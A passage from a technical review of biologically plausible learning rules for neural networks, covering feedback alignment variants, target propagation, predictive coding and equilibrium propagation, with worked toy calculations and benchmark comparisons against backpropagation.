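Sign symmetry matches only the signs of the feedback weights to those of the forward weights, and gives all the feedback weights in a layer the same magnitude. *Biologically-Plausible Learning Algorithms Can Scale to Large Datasets* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports a top-1 error of 37.91% for sign symmetry on ResNet-18, compared with 33.14% for backpropagation and 90.52% for feedback alignment. On AlexNet, an older network without shortcut connections, sign symmetry had a slightly lower error than backpropagation (47.57% compared with 49.15%). *Feedback alignment in deep convolutional networks* (Moskovitz, Litwin-Kumar and Abbott, 2018) also reports that matching signs could be enough for competitive performance.

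In their simulations, Xiao and colleagues still copied the sign of every forward weight at each backward step, which is weight transport reduced to one bit per synapse. They suggest that a brain could avoid the copying if chemical signals guided the two pathways into matching positions during development, and that Dale's principle would make this simpler. But this scheme requires that weights never change sign during learning, and the weights in the ImageNet networks were free to do so.

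### Matching without reciprocal connections

Another problem with Kolen–Pollack and the weight mirror as models of the brain is that both end with nearly symmetric weights, which cortex does not appear to have. In *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry*, Ji-An and Benna (2024) estimate an angle of about 78° between forward and feedback weights, where 0° would be perfect symmetry. They base this on measurements of local cortical circuits in which only about 31% of connected pairs of neurons have connections in both directions.

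Their method, product feedback alignment, adds a population of neurons to the feedback path. The error first passes through fixed random weights B to the added neurons, and then through learned weights R to the hidden layer:

ē = B e

δ = (R ē) ⊙ φ′(a)

R ← R − η h ēᵀ − λR

The whole feedback path multiplies the error by RB. Apart from decay, each update changes this product by −η h eᵀBᵀB. If BᵀB is close to the identity matrix, RB receives nearly the same update as W2ᵀ. The Kolen–Pollack argument then applies to the product, and RB approaches W2ᵀ even though neither R nor B resembles it.

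A random B of suitable scale approximately meets this condition when the added population is much larger than the layer whose errors it receives. Ji-An and Benna made the population ten times larger, and on MNIST the angle between RB and W2ᵀ settled at about 18°. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 reached 68.46% top-1 accuracy, compared with 69.69% for backpropagation and 64.63% for sign symmetry. A version in which BᵀB is exactly the identity reached 69.30%, but it is not obvious how a brain could produce such a precise matrix.

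Product feedback alignment does not require any pair of neurons to connect in both directions, so the angle between the forward and feedback weights can be 90°, which means they are unrelated. The estimate for cortex is 78°, which is somewhat more symmetric, and Ji-An and Benna suggest that a mixture of learning rules could produce it. The method needs many extra neurons, and each neuron in the main network must still keep its activation separate from its error.

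### Detecting mismatches from spike timing

The methods so far use continuous activations instead of spikes. *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment* (Guerguiev, Kording and Richards, 2019) derived a rule for learning feedback weights in spiking networks. *Overcoming the Weight Transport Problem via Spike-Timing-Dependent Weight Inference* (Ahmad, Ambrogioni and van Gerven, 2020) showed how to infer a synapse's strength from spike timing alone.

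*Weight transport through spike timing for robust local gradients* (Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) developed this idea into spike-based alignment learning, which uses small random variations in when neurons fire. Suppose neuron A makes neuron B fire soon afterwards 10% of the time, while B makes A fire only 4% of the time. Each synapse between them can detect this imbalance from the two neurons' spikes and adjust until the two directions match, without needing to receive the other synapse's strength.

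According to the University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026), the rule aligned the connections in every network the team tried, from models of cortical circuits to image classifiers. Networks using the rule recognized images much better than networks that could not correct their asymmetries, but less accurately than those trained with backpropagation. Mihai Petrovici, who leads the group, said the aim was not to replace backpropagation on conventional computers. The more immediate use is in brain-inspired chips, whose components are never identical. EBRAINS's *Using noise to regulate information flow in neural networks* notes that the rule continuously adapts to these differences.

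Spike-based alignment learning uses more biologically plausible signals than the weight mirror, since spikes and noise are plentiful in the brain. However, it compares the connections in the two directions between a pair of neurons and pushes them toward equal strength, so it does not explain how the many cortical pairs connected in only one direction would learn.

### Circuits that assemble themselves

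All these rules still need someone to design their wiring. In *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning*, Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2024) argue that a model of learning is plausible only if biology could build the learning circuit. "The brain has to organize itself," Qianli Liao said in Michalowski's 2026 article *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*. According to the article, the work appeared in *PNAS* on 9 October 2026.

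The team's circuit, the self-assembling motif, has an ascending stream of neurons that processes the input and a descending stream that carries errors. The two streams can have different widths, and their neurons don't have to be paired one-to-one. Forward weights W connect the layers of the ascending stream, and feedback weights B connect those of the descending stream. Cross-connections V run from the ascending stream to the descending one, and cross-connections U run back. All four sets of weights start at random values.

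All four also learn by the same kind of rule, in which a synapse changes by the product of its input and a signal at the receiving neuron, minus a decay term. For W and B, that signal arrives through the cross-connections from the other stream, while for U and V it is the receiving neuron's own activity. The cross-connections guide learning but do not drive the activity of the neurons they reach.

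U and V connect the same groups of neurons in opposite directions, so both receive the same product of activities, and by the Kolen–Pollack argument U approaches Vᵀ. The original Kolen–Pollack rule is the special case in which the cross-connections are frozen one-to-one links. Once U and V have nearly stopped changing, and provided that the descending stream is at least as wide as the ascending one and the cross-connections have full rank, the forward update becomes approximately

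W ← W − η H ∂L/∂W − λW

where H = UUᵀ. This matrix is positive definite, which means that multiplying the gradient by it can never turn the gradient by 90° or more. Apart from the decay term, a small enough step therefore lowers the loss. H acts as a learning rate that differs between directions and that the circuit learns for itself.

*A Cortical Motif for Learning with Vectorized Errors* (draft, February 2026) reports results for small fully connected networks, averaged over five runs. On CIFAR-10, the self-assembling motif reached 51.91% accuracy, compared with 50.36% for backpropagation, 49.35% for the weight mirror, 48.16% for Kolen–Pollack and 47.85% for feedback alignment. When only W could change, accuracy was about 40%, no better than a linear network. Letting U change as well raised it to about 46%, and all four sets had to change to reach backpropagation's level.

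The win over backpropagation is weak evidence because the team chose the best of 64 learning-rate combinations for its own method. The test also barely distinguishes good credit assignment from poor, since even fixed random feedback came within 3 points of backpropagation. The ablation is more informative because it shows that the circuit needs its learned cross-connections.

The self-assembling motif assumes less wiring than its predecessors, but it still needs the two streams to exist already, with cross-connections that influence learning without driving activity. The team argues that any stable perceptual system would need something similar, because strong driving loops between the streams would cause runaway activity. The network also finishes its forward pass before the descending stream starts, and a separate module has to compute a signed error for every output.

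### Sending back targets

In target propagation, feedback gives each hidden layer a target, the activation it should have had, and the layer adjusts its incoming weights to get closer to that target. In the best-known version, difference target propagation, which Dong-Hyun Lee and colleagues introduced in 2015, the feedback connections learn an approximate inverse of the layer above by trying to reconstruct that layer's input from its output.

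Training first moves the output y a little toward the correct answer, which gives an output target ŷ. The hidden layer's target is then

ĥ = h + g(ŷ) − g(y)

If g were a perfect inverse, g(y) would equal h and the target would be g(ŷ). A learned inverse makes mistakes, so without the subtraction the hidden layer would receive a wrong target even when the output was already right.

In the toy network with w2 = 2, the inverse divides by 2. Moving the output from 1 to 0.9 gives a hidden target of 0.5 + 0.45 − 0.5 = 0.45, which produces an output of 0.9. Backpropagation would instead multiply the error by 2. With one hidden unit, the difference affects only the size of the step, but with more units it also affects the direction. Suppose two hidden units each feed their own output, with weights of 2 and 0.5, and both outputs have an error of 1. Backpropagation's error signal is (2, 0.5), while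 the inverse gives (0.5, 2), and the cosine between them is 0.47.

Target propagation avoids weight transport, and it needs no separate channel for signed errors because targets are ordinary activations. But each neuron has to compare its activation with its target, and the inverses need their own training. Bartunov and colleagues tested variants of target propagation in 2018. The variants did well on MNIST and CIFAR, but Xiao and colleagues report that they did significantly worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues caution that the tested networks did not share weights between positions in the image, which limited their size, so the learning rule may not be the only cause of the poor result.

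In 2020, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues showed that target propagation is closer to Gauss–Newton optimisation, which rescales each step using the curvature of the loss, than to gradient descent. They also traced part of the problem to a basic flaw in difference target propagation, which arises when a layer has no exact inverse. This is usually the case, because a layer with more inputs than outputs gives the same output for many different inputs. To fix the flaw, they trained the feedback connections with a new reconstruction loss.

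Other changes to target propagation brought it closer to backpropagation. In 2020, Ahmad, van Gerven and Ambrogioni proposed GAIT-prop, which uses targets that differ only slightly from the current activations. Its updates equal backpropagation's when the weight matrices are orthogonal, because the inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose. In 2022, Maxence Ernoult and colleagues trained the feedback so that its response to small changes matched the transpose of the forward layer's response. They reported the best results to that point for difference target propagation on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Feedback connections trained this way learn essentially what a weight mirror learns, but they send desired activations instead of errors.

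## Predictive-coding networks

Like target propagation, predictive coding gives each hidden layer a target activation, but it doesn't need learned inverses. Training fixes the output at the correct answer and lets the hidden activations adjust until they fit both the input and that answer as closely as possible. Each weight then changes in proportion to the mismatch remaining at its layer.

Predictive-coding networks began as a theory of vision. In 1999, Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed that each area of the visual cortex sends a prediction of activity to the area below it, and that the lower area sends back only what the prediction missed. This could explain why some neurons respond strongly to a short bar but weakly to a long one. Higher areas predict the long bar well, so little error remains. In 2017, James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed that a similar scheme could train a network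 on labelled examples with a local learning rule.

Supervised predictive-coding networks usually reverse the direction of prediction, but the mathematics is the same. In Rao and Ballard's theory, higher areas predict sensory input, whereas a classifier predicts the label from the image.

### Energy and settling

In an ordinary network, the layer below fixes the hidden activation h completely. In a predictive-coding network, h is free to differ from the value that the layer below predicts. A network with one hidden layer has two prediction errors:

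ε1 = h − φ(W1 x)

ε2 = t − W2 h

The second is the output error with its sign reversed. The energy adds up the squares of both:

E = ½‖ε1‖² + ½‖ε2‖²

Training on an example starts with an ordinary forward pass, which makes ε1 zero and leaves all the energy at the output. The output is then clamped at the target t, and the hidden activations settle by moving down the slope of the energy in steps of size γ, with the weights fixed:

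h ← h − γ(ε1 − W2ᵀ ε2)

Once the activations have settled, each weight changes by the error at its receiving end times the activity at its sending end:

W2 ← W2 + η ε2 hᵀ

W1 ← W1 + η (ε1 ⊙ φ′(a)) xᵀ

Deeper networks have one squared error per layer, and each hidden layer settles using only its own error and the next layer's. The trained network needs only a forward pass to classify a new image, because with no target, that pass already brings the energy to zero.

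In the toy network with x = 1, w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2, the forward pass gives h = 0.5 and an output of 1. Clamping the output at the target of 0 creates an output error of −1. With γ = 0.1, the hidden activation moves from 0.5 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15, halving its distance from 0.1 at each step. It converges to 0.1, where the effects of the two errors on its update cancel. The errors are then ε1 = 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 and ε2 = 0 − 2 × 0.1 = −0.2, and the energy has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1.

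The resulting updates are −0.4η for w1 and −0.02η for w2, compared with −2η and −0.5η for backpropagation. The two updates point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98, but predictive coding changes w1 by 20 times as much as w2, compared with 4 times for backpropagation. They differ because the settled energy in this network equals the ordinary loss divided by 1 + w2². Lowering w2 reduces the loss but also reduces the divisor, so changing w2 lowers the energy only slightly. Under some conditions the two rules agree exactly, as a later section explains.

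Predictive coding avoids some objections to backpropagation. Feedback changes the activity of neurons, as it does in cortex, and the weight update is strictly local if each neuron's error is available at its synapses. However, predictive coding still requires weight transport, because settling multiplies ε2 by W2ᵀ. Shen and Li (2026), in *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks*, acknowledge that predictive coding assumes symmetric weights just as backpropagation does, and that nobody has yet combined their version with learned feedback weights. The network also needs some way to represent signed errors, usually with dedicated error units, and its weights can be updated only after the activations settle.

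### Prospective configuration

Backpropagation changes the weights first, and the activations differ only the next time the network runs. In predictive coding, the activations first move to values that would produce the right answer or something close to it, and the weights then change to bring the network's forward predictions closer to those values. Yuhang Song and colleagues named this order prospective configuration in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (2024). In the toy network, h drops to 0.1 before any weight changes, and the update to w1 then moves the forward prediction of h from 0.5 toward 0.1.

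Song and colleagues argue that this reduces interference, in which learning one thing damages something the network already knew. They use the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. If the bear smells the salmon but hears nothing because of an ear injury, it should stop expecting the sound but continue to expect the smell.

For example, suppose an input of 1 feeds one hidden unit, which feeds one output for sound and one for smell, and all three weights are 1. Both predictions are then 1, while the targets are 0 for sound and 1 for smell. Backpropagation lowers the weight into the hidden unit and the weight to the sound output by η each. For a small η, the predicted sound falls by 2η, but the predicted smell also falls by η, because both depend on the hidden unit.

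In predictive coding, the hidden unit settles at 2/3, leaving errors of −1/3 at the hidden unit, −2/3 at the sound output and +1/3 at the smell output. The weight into the hidden unit falls by η/3 and the sound weight by 4η/9, while the smell weight rises by 2η/9, partly offsetting the effect of the hidden unit's change on the smell output. The predicted sound therefore falls by 7η/9 and the predicted smell by only η/9. For the same correction to the sound, predictive coding lowers the predicted smell less than a third as much as backpropagation does.

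In their experiments, Song and colleagues reported that predictive coding learned better than backpropagation when examples arrived one at a time, when there were few of them, and when the network had to learn several tasks in turn. Animals often learn under these conditions, whereas standard benchmarks use large, shuffled datasets.

This advantage may not carry over to the networks with the best benchmark scores. Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues (2025) accept in *ePC* that predictive coding has shown benefits for online and continual learning, but the best settings in their image-classification experiments were consistently those that made predictive coding approximate backpropagation. Prospective configuration requires the activations to change substantially before the weights do. If the activations barely change, the updates resemble backpropagation's and most of the protection against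 interference disappears.

### The fall in accuracy with depth

Until recently, most papers on predictive coding used their own small tasks, which made the results hard to compare. Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks*, released a faster software library and a common set of tests. The networks included VGG-5, VGG-7 and VGG-9, which are plain convolutional networks with five, seven and nine layers, and the residual network ResNet-18. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

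| Method | VGG-5 | VGG-7 | VGG-9 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation (squared error) | 89.43% | 89.91% | 90.02% | 93.21% |
| Standard predictive coding (squared error) | 87.98% | 81.91% | 75.33% | 53.74% |
| Incremental predictive coding | 85.51% | 80.15% | 79.02% | 70.44% |
| Predictive coding with centred nudging | 89.47% | 88.40% | 87.19% | 55.29% |

Incremental predictive coding updates the weights at every settling step instead of only at the end. This removes the separate learning phase and makes training more stable, so accuracy falls by 15 points instead of 34 between VGG-5 and ResNet-18. Centred nudging comes from equilibrium propagation, covered in the next section. It pushes the output slightly toward the target in some passes through the data and slightly away from it in others, instead of clamping the output at the target. It matches backpropagation on VGG-5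 and loses only about 2 points by VGG-9, but it fails on ResNet-18.

In deeper networks, predictive coding falls further behind backpropagation when the data is harder. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. On this dataset, VGG-5 trained by predictive coding with centred nudging reached 46.38% top-1 accuracy, slightly above backpropagation's 44.90%. On the deeper ResNet-18, the best predictive-coding variant reached 15.95%, while backpropagation reached at least 55%.

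Shallow networks did well at compressing and reconstructing images. For this task, the data goes at the predicted end of the network, as in Rao and Ballard's theory, and settling finds a compressed code that reproduces it. On photographs of faces, incremental predictive coding had a squared error of 0.0013 per pixel, compared with 0.0033 for an autoencoder trained by backpropagation. The autoencoder also needed an extra three-layer network to compute the code, which predictive coding finds by settling. However, predictive coding takes more computation because every image needs many settling steps.

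### Why the error fades

Depth causes trouble because the error starts at the output and spreads backward one layer per settling step, shrinking each time. Consider a chain of ten weights, all equal to 1, with an input of 1 and a target of 0. If the chain settles completely, each of its ten prediction errors is −0.1. But with γ = 0.1, the last hidden unit moves by only 0.1 in the first step. This creates an error of the same size, which moves the unit before it by 0.01 in the second step. The hidden unit nearest the input first moves in the ninth step, by one billionth.

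Goemaere and colleagues give a general rule that the first signal to reach a layer d layers from the output is proportional to γᵈ. Typical values of γ are between 0.01 and 0.1. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number to one about 100 million times larger leaves the larger number unchanged, so the signal disappears after four to eight layers. Later steps deliver more signal, but slowly. In a 20-layer linear network, a usable signal took nearly 100 steps to reach the bottom, and deep nonlinear networks needed more than 100,000 steps to settle properly.

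If settling ends before the error signal reaches the layers near the input, those layers stay at their random starting values. This is hard to notice because activations that have not started changing look the same as activations that have finished. Goemaere and colleagues also suggest that only badly misclassified images produce errors large enough to reach the early layers, so different layers may train on different parts of the data.

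Small steps keep settling stable but stop the error from spreading, and taking larger steps does not solve the problem. In a three-layer network, Pinchetti and colleagues found that the energy in the first hidden layer was about a million times lower than in the last layer when the step size γ was 0.01. The two energies were about equal when γ was 1, but accuracy was much worse.

Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, identify another problem near the output, where large errors pull the activations far from their forward-pass values. The weight updates then use activations that the network will not have when it classifies an image. In the toy network, the update to w2 uses h = 0.1, but after an update with η = 0.1 the forward pass still gives h = 0.46. These mismatches can build up over many layers.

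### Rebalancing the layers

Qi and colleagues strengthen the signal with precision weighting, an idea from neuroscience in which the brain increases or decreases the influence of some prediction errors. Their "spiking precision" divides the error by γ when the signal first reaches a layer. The settling step then multiplies it by γ, so the signal passes on at full strength. Settling then continues with normal small steps. An alternative, "decaying precision", gives each layer a similar boost when the signal arrives and then reduces the boost exponentially.

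Qi and colleagues deal with the drift in activations by comparing each settled activation with the prediction from the original forward pass instead of the prediction after settling. In the toy network, the output error used to update w2 becomes 0 − 1 = −1 instead of −0.2, which is the same size as the error backpropagation would use. The network has to store the original predictions until the update, which they acknowledge makes the rule less plausible.

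On a ten-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, standard predictive coding reached 72.75% accuracy, and spiking precision combined with the new update reached 92.07%, compared with 92.21% for backpropagation. On a 15-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, accuracy rose from about 23% to 53.04%, compared with 53.21% for backpropagation. The Tiny ImageNet result also depended on a change to batch normalisation, which rescales activations using their average and spread over a batch of images. The team stopped it from updating its running averages during settling, when the network processes the same batch many times.

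The Tiny ImageNet result needed all three changes. Spiking precision alone reached only 18.36%, and the new weight update alone reached 31.61%. The energies also remained very uneven in the networks that learned well, which suggests that an even distribution is not strictly necessary. Qi and colleagues say that the cause of the imbalance and its relation to accuracy are still poorly understood. The abstract of the 2026 version of *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* also reports a problem specific to networks like ResNet-18, where energy travels faster through the shortcut connections than through the main path.

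In *μPC* (2025), Francesco Innocenti, El Mehdi Achour and Christopher Buckley instead changed how the network is scaled. They used Depth-μP, which scales each layer's contribution according to the network's width and depth so that signals neither explode nor vanish as the network grows, and trained residual networks of up to 128 layers on simple classification tasks. This shows that predictive coding can remain stable at great depth, but not that it can use the depth well. The networks were fully connected, and Shen and Li quote the paper as describing its own CIFAR-10 performance as "far from SOTA", meaning far below the best published results. Goemaere and colleagues also found that the exponential decay persists in μPC.

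Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), at KAIST in South Korea, report the strongest results in comparisons with backpropagation. *Stable and Scalable Deep Predictive Coding Networks with Meta-Prediction Errors* attributes the instability of deep predictive-coding networks to errors that concentrate at the two ends of the network, and that explode or vanish depending on the variance of the weights. The group controls this variance by normalising the weights. They also train the network to reduce "meta-prediction errors", the prediction errors of its prediction errors, which makes settling behave more like a linear process. Koo Bon-hyuk reports in the *Herald Business* (2026) that the method was more accurate than backpropagation in 29 of 30 experiments. Goemaere and colleagues note that the method assumes fixed predictions, so it is not an exact version of predictive coding.

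### Settling the errors instead of the activations

Goemaere and colleagues remove the decay by changing which quantities settle. Their method, error-based predictive coding, treats the prediction errors as the variables and computes the activations from them. The network runs forward from the input, adding each layer's error to its activation on the way:

h_l = φ(W_l h_{l−1}) + ε_l

The output now depends directly on every error, so the slope of the energy is available for all layers at once. In the chain of ten weights, a first step of size 0.1 takes every hidden error to its final value of −0.1, whereas the first step of ordinary settling moves only one unit. The toy network settles to the same h = 0.1 as before, because both methods minimise the same energy.

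The method's settling process is not local, because each step runs a forward pass and then a backward pass of the kind backpropagation uses to find how the output depends on each error. The weight updates still use only local quantities, but computing those quantities requires an operation that neurons are not known to perform. Goemaere and colleagues present the method as a faster way to simulate predictive coding on digital computers, intended to help engineers design analogue chips that could settle physically. Such chips would not need the small discrete steps that cause the decay in simulation, but nobody has built them yet.

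This method works well as a simulation tool. It settled a 20-layer linear network over 100 times faster than the standard method. A ResNet-18 trained with it reached 92.17% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.36% for backpropagation. The gap was larger in some other tests, such as VGG-9 on CIFAR-100, where it reached 61.35% and backpropagation reached 66.28%. These results show that predictive coding can train deep networks when settling is efficient. But because the best settings approximated backpropagation, the results are weaker evidence that a distinct learning rule works at this depth.

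Shen and Li start from the error-based method and remove its automatic backward pass. They point out that the derivative of a typical layer is a product of three simple factors, so each layer can compute the signal for the layer below from the error it receives:

Wᵀ(s ⊙ φ′(a) ⊙ ε)

Here s is the scaling applied by normalisation, which must stay fixed during settling. Without normalisation, s = 1 and the expression is, as they acknowledge, the textbook formula for one step of backpropagation. They claim that every factor is available locally, provided that the feedback connections already mirror the forward ones.

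On VGG-5 with CIFAR-10, the full method reached 88.25% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 81.62% without the slope φ′ and to 27.42% with random feedback weights. The full method did better on deeper networks, reaching 93.57% on VGG-9 and 92.76% on ResNet-18. Shen and Li trained the same two networks with backpropagation, using the same recipe, and got 92.43% and 91.54%. On CIFAR-100, however, backpropagation was 0.84 points ahead on VGG-9 when they tuned both methods in the same way.

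However, the algorithm may succeed because it is very close to backpropagation. It calculates the output error once and holds it fixed, and it takes the slopes from the original forward pass. Settling stops when each layer's error equals the error above it multiplied by the slope and the transposed weights, which is the formula for backpropagation's δ. In the toy network, the hidden error would settle at −2, as in backpropagation, instead of −0.4. This would also explain why a single settling step already gave 87.64% on VGG-5. Shen and Li suggest that settling might act as regularisation that improves on backpropagation, but they call this an untested hypothesis.

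### Sending the output error directly

In *Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen–Pollack Feedback Alignment*, Casnici, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) use direct feedback alignment to start the settling process. After the forward pass, each layer receives the output error through its own feedback matrix and makes a preliminary change to its weights. The stored activations no longer match what the new weights predict, so every layer immediately has a prediction error. The network then takes one ordinary settling step and updates its weights again.

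The feedback matrices are also learned, each changing by the product of its layer's settled activity and the output error, as in the Kolen–Pollack rule. Casnici and colleagues show that in linear networks, a feedback matrix that skips several layers converges to a value that reflects the whole chain of forward weights above it, rather than to the transpose of a single forward matrix.

On VGG-9 with Tiny ImageNet, this method reached 35.04% accuracy, compared with 21.78% for standard predictive coding, 31.50% for centred nudging and 45.51% for backpropagation. One pass through the data took 54 seconds, against 158 for standard predictive coding and 38 for backpropagation. Centred nudging remained more accurate on the CIFAR datasets. The method requires a detailed broadcast of the output error in addition to local signals, and its settling step still uses transposed weights. It solves the delay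 without a full backward pass, but its accuracy falls further below that of backpropagation than the accuracy of methods that more closely resemble backpropagation.

### Baselines and transformers

The comparisons with backpropagation depend heavily on how well the researchers tuned it. In the 2024 benchmark, backpropagation scored 60.63% on CIFAR-100 using VGG-9 and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Shen and Li raised this to 71.90% by changing the learning rate and other training settings, including how they altered the training images. This 11-point gain is larger than most of the differences between the repaired methods and backpropagation. A win of a few points over a standard baseline, including those in the KAIST experiments, may therefore reflect the training settings more than the learning rule. The fall in accuracy with depth is better supported, because it appears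 when the same method trains networks of different sizes, whereas backpropagation's accuracy rises with depth.

The tests of these repairs also use image classification. A transformer is harder to train with the standard energy because its attention layers turn scores into proportions that add up to 1, and squared error is a poor measure of the mismatch between sets of proportions. In 2022, Pinchetti and colleagues extended predictive coding to other kinds of error and used it to train a small transformer language model. This showed that the method could handle attention, but did not test whether it scales. Qi and colleagues still listed small transformers as future work in 2025, and Shen and Li did the same for attention-based networks in 2026. Their formula covers the ordinary layers inside a transformer block, but attention mixes information between words in a way that depends on the input,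 so its derivative does not reduce to the same three factors.

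## Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation nudges the output toward its target. The network settles once without the nudge and once with it, and each weight changes according to the difference between the two settled states. As the nudge gets weaker, this difference divided by the nudge's strength approaches the exact gradient of the loss. Predictive coding instead clamps the output at its target, which can move the activations a long way and make the weight updates differ from backpropagation's.

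### Contrastive Hebbian learning

The idea of comparing two settled states is older. Javier Movellan described a version called contrastive Hebbian learning in 1990, for continuous Hopfield networks. In a Hopfield network, every connection works in both directions with the same weight, and the activity always moves downhill on an energy function. Scellier and Bengio (2016), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, write the energy as

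E = ½ Σ s_i² − ½ Σ W_ij φ(s_i) φ(s_j) − Σ b_i φ(s_i)

Here s_i is the state of unit i, φ(s_i) is its firing rate, and b_i is a constant input to the unit. The middle sum runs over all pairs of different units. It lowers the energy when units joined by a positive weight are active together.

Contrastive Hebbian learning holds the input fixed and lets the network settle twice. In the free phase, the output units settle along with the hidden units and give the network's prediction. In the clamped phase, the outputs stay at the correct answer while the hidden units settle around them. The weight between two units then changes by the difference in the product of their firing rates:

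ΔW_ij = η [φ(s_i)φ(s_j) clamped − φ(s_i)φ(s_j) free]

If two units fire at 0.6 and 0.5 in the free phase and at 0.7 and 0.6 in the clamped phase, the product of their activities rises from 0.30 to 0.42 and the weight grows by 0.12η. The rule strengthens connections that support the right answer and weakens those that support the network's own answer. When the two answers agree, the terms cancel and learning stops.

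This rule is strictly local, but it lowers the energy of the clamped state minus the energy of the free state, rather than following the gradient of the loss. Movellan pointed out that if the two phases settle in different minima of the energy function, this difference can become negative and learning usually deteriorates.

Even with a single valley, the updates can be far from backpropagation's. With the predictive-coding energy, the free phase leaves no prediction errors, so its term in the update vanishes and contrastive Hebbian learning becomes ordinary predictive coding. In the toy network, that gave w1 only a fifth of backpropagation's update. In 2003, Xiaohui Xie and Sebastian Seung found conditions under which contrastive Hebbian learning matches backpropagation, but the feedback connections had to be extremely weak, and layers far from the output needed exponentially larger learning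 rates to compensate.

### Nudging instead of clamping

Scellier and Bengio replaced the clamp with a weak pull. They added the loss to the energy, multiplied by a small number β:

F = E + βL

Training on one example then takes four steps:

1. Hold the input fixed, set β to zero, and let the network settle. The output is its prediction.
2. Record the slope ∂F/∂w at each connection. For the Hopfield energy, this is minus the product of the two firing rates.
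3. Set β to a small value, let the network settle again, and record the same slopes. With the squared-error loss, the nudge pulls each output toward its target with a force of β(t − y). The hidden units move only as the change at the output spreads back to them.
4. Change each weight by Δw = −(η/β)(∂F/∂w nudged − ∂F/∂w free).

In equilibrium propagation, the same neurons and connections carry the prediction forward and the error back. Luis Almeida and Fernando Pineda had separately published recurrent backpropagation in 1987, which computes the same gradient in networks that settle, but its second phase needed a different, linearised computation.

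### Why the difference gives the gradient

The proof considers the value of F once the network has settled. This value, G, depends only on the weights and on β. Changing β affects G directly, because β multiplies the loss, and indirectly, because the activations move. But the settled state is where the slope of F with respect to every activation is zero, so the indirect effect vanishes. The same holds for changing a weight, which leaves

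dG/dβ = L

dG/dw = ∂F/∂w

Differentiating G by β and then by w gives the same result as doing it in the other order. Therefore

dL/dw = d/dβ (∂F/∂w)

At β = 0, the left side is the gradient of the loss for the network's actual prediction. The right side is the rate at which a locally available quantity changes as the nudge turns on, which the two settled states estimate:

dL/dw = lim (β → 0) of (1/β)(∂F/∂w nudged − ∂F/∂w free)

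The argument requires a smooth energy and a nudged state that stays close to the free one, but it doesn't require the network to have layers. A small enough nudge keeps the network in the same valley of the energy, which avoids the problem Movellan found.

### One-sided and centred estimates

With the predictive-coding energy, the total energy of the toy network is

F = ½(h − w1 x)² + ½(y − w2 h)² + ½β(y − t)²

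As before, x = 1, w1 = 0.5, w2 = 2 and t = 0. The free phase is the ordinary forward pass, with h = 0.5, y = 1 and no prediction errors. With β = 0.01, the network settles at h ≈ 0.481 and y ≈ 0.952, which leaves errors of −0.01905 at the hidden unit and −0.00952 at the output. Multiplying each error by the activity at the sending end and dividing by β gives the updates, shown here without the factor η:

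| Nudge | Update to w1 | Update to w2 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.01 | −1.905 | −0.458 |
| β = −0.01 | −2.105 | −0.548 |
| Average of the two | −2.005 | −0.503 |
| Backpropagation | −2 | −0.5 |

A negative β pushes the output away from the target. Its estimate is too large in magnitude by about as much as the positive-β estimate is too small, so most of the error cancels in the average. For w1, the one-sided estimate is −2/(1 + 5β) and the average is −2/(1 − 25β²). Halving a small β therefore halves the error of the one-sided estimate but divides the error of the average by four. The average loses this advantage when the nudge is too strong. At β = 0.1, the one-sided estimate is −1.333 and the average is −2.667, both 0.667 away from the correct value of −2.

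Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deep ConvNets*, identified the one-sided error as the reason equilibrium propagation had failed on images harder than MNIST. Their centred scheme settles freely, then with +β, then with −β, and uses only the two nudged states for the update:

Δw = −(η/2β)(∂F/∂w at +β − ∂F/∂w at −β)

### Nudging around a circle

The centred scheme still needs a small β, and the resulting small differences in activity are easily lost in noise. *Holomorphic Equilibrium Propagation Computes Exact Gradients Through Finite Size Oscillations* (Laborieux and Zenke, 2022) shows how to use larger nudges without biasing the gradient estimate. The method lets β take complex values, so the activations become complex too. The energy must be holomorphic, meaning differentiable as a function of complex numbers.

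Instead of taking two opposite values, β moves around a circle centred on zero. With N evenly spaced points β_k on the circle, the estimate is

dL/dw ≈ (1/N) Σ (∂F/∂w at β_k) / β_k

With two points, this is the centred estimate. Using more points cancels higher powers of β, and in the limit of a full circle only the exact gradient remains. In the toy network with a circle of radius 0.1, the nudges of 0.1 and −0.1 give updates to w1 of −1.333 and −4. The two imaginary nudges contribute −1.6 each after their imaginary parts cancel. The average of all four is −2.133, and with eight points it is −2.008. The circle must stay inside the region where the network can settle. In the toy network, its radius must be less than 0.2 because the energy no longer has a minimum at β = −0.2.

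Laborieux and Zenke tested equilibrium propagation on MNIST with random noise in every neuron. With one-sided nudges of 0.1, the noise raised the test error from 1.87% to 88.7%. With stronger nudges of 0.4, it still raised the error, but only from 2.24% to 3.01%. The holomorphic method with the same nudge strength had an error of 1.97% without noise and 1.96% with it.

Circling the nudge strength β continuously can also remove the separate phases. The activity of every neuron then oscillates, and each synapse can extract the gradient from the oscillation in the product of its two neurons' activities. A network trained this way reached an error of 2.05% on MNIST without noise. However, the network has to settle much faster than the nudge oscillates, and the weights have to change much more slowly than the nudge. Estimating the gradient accurately took about ten oscillations.

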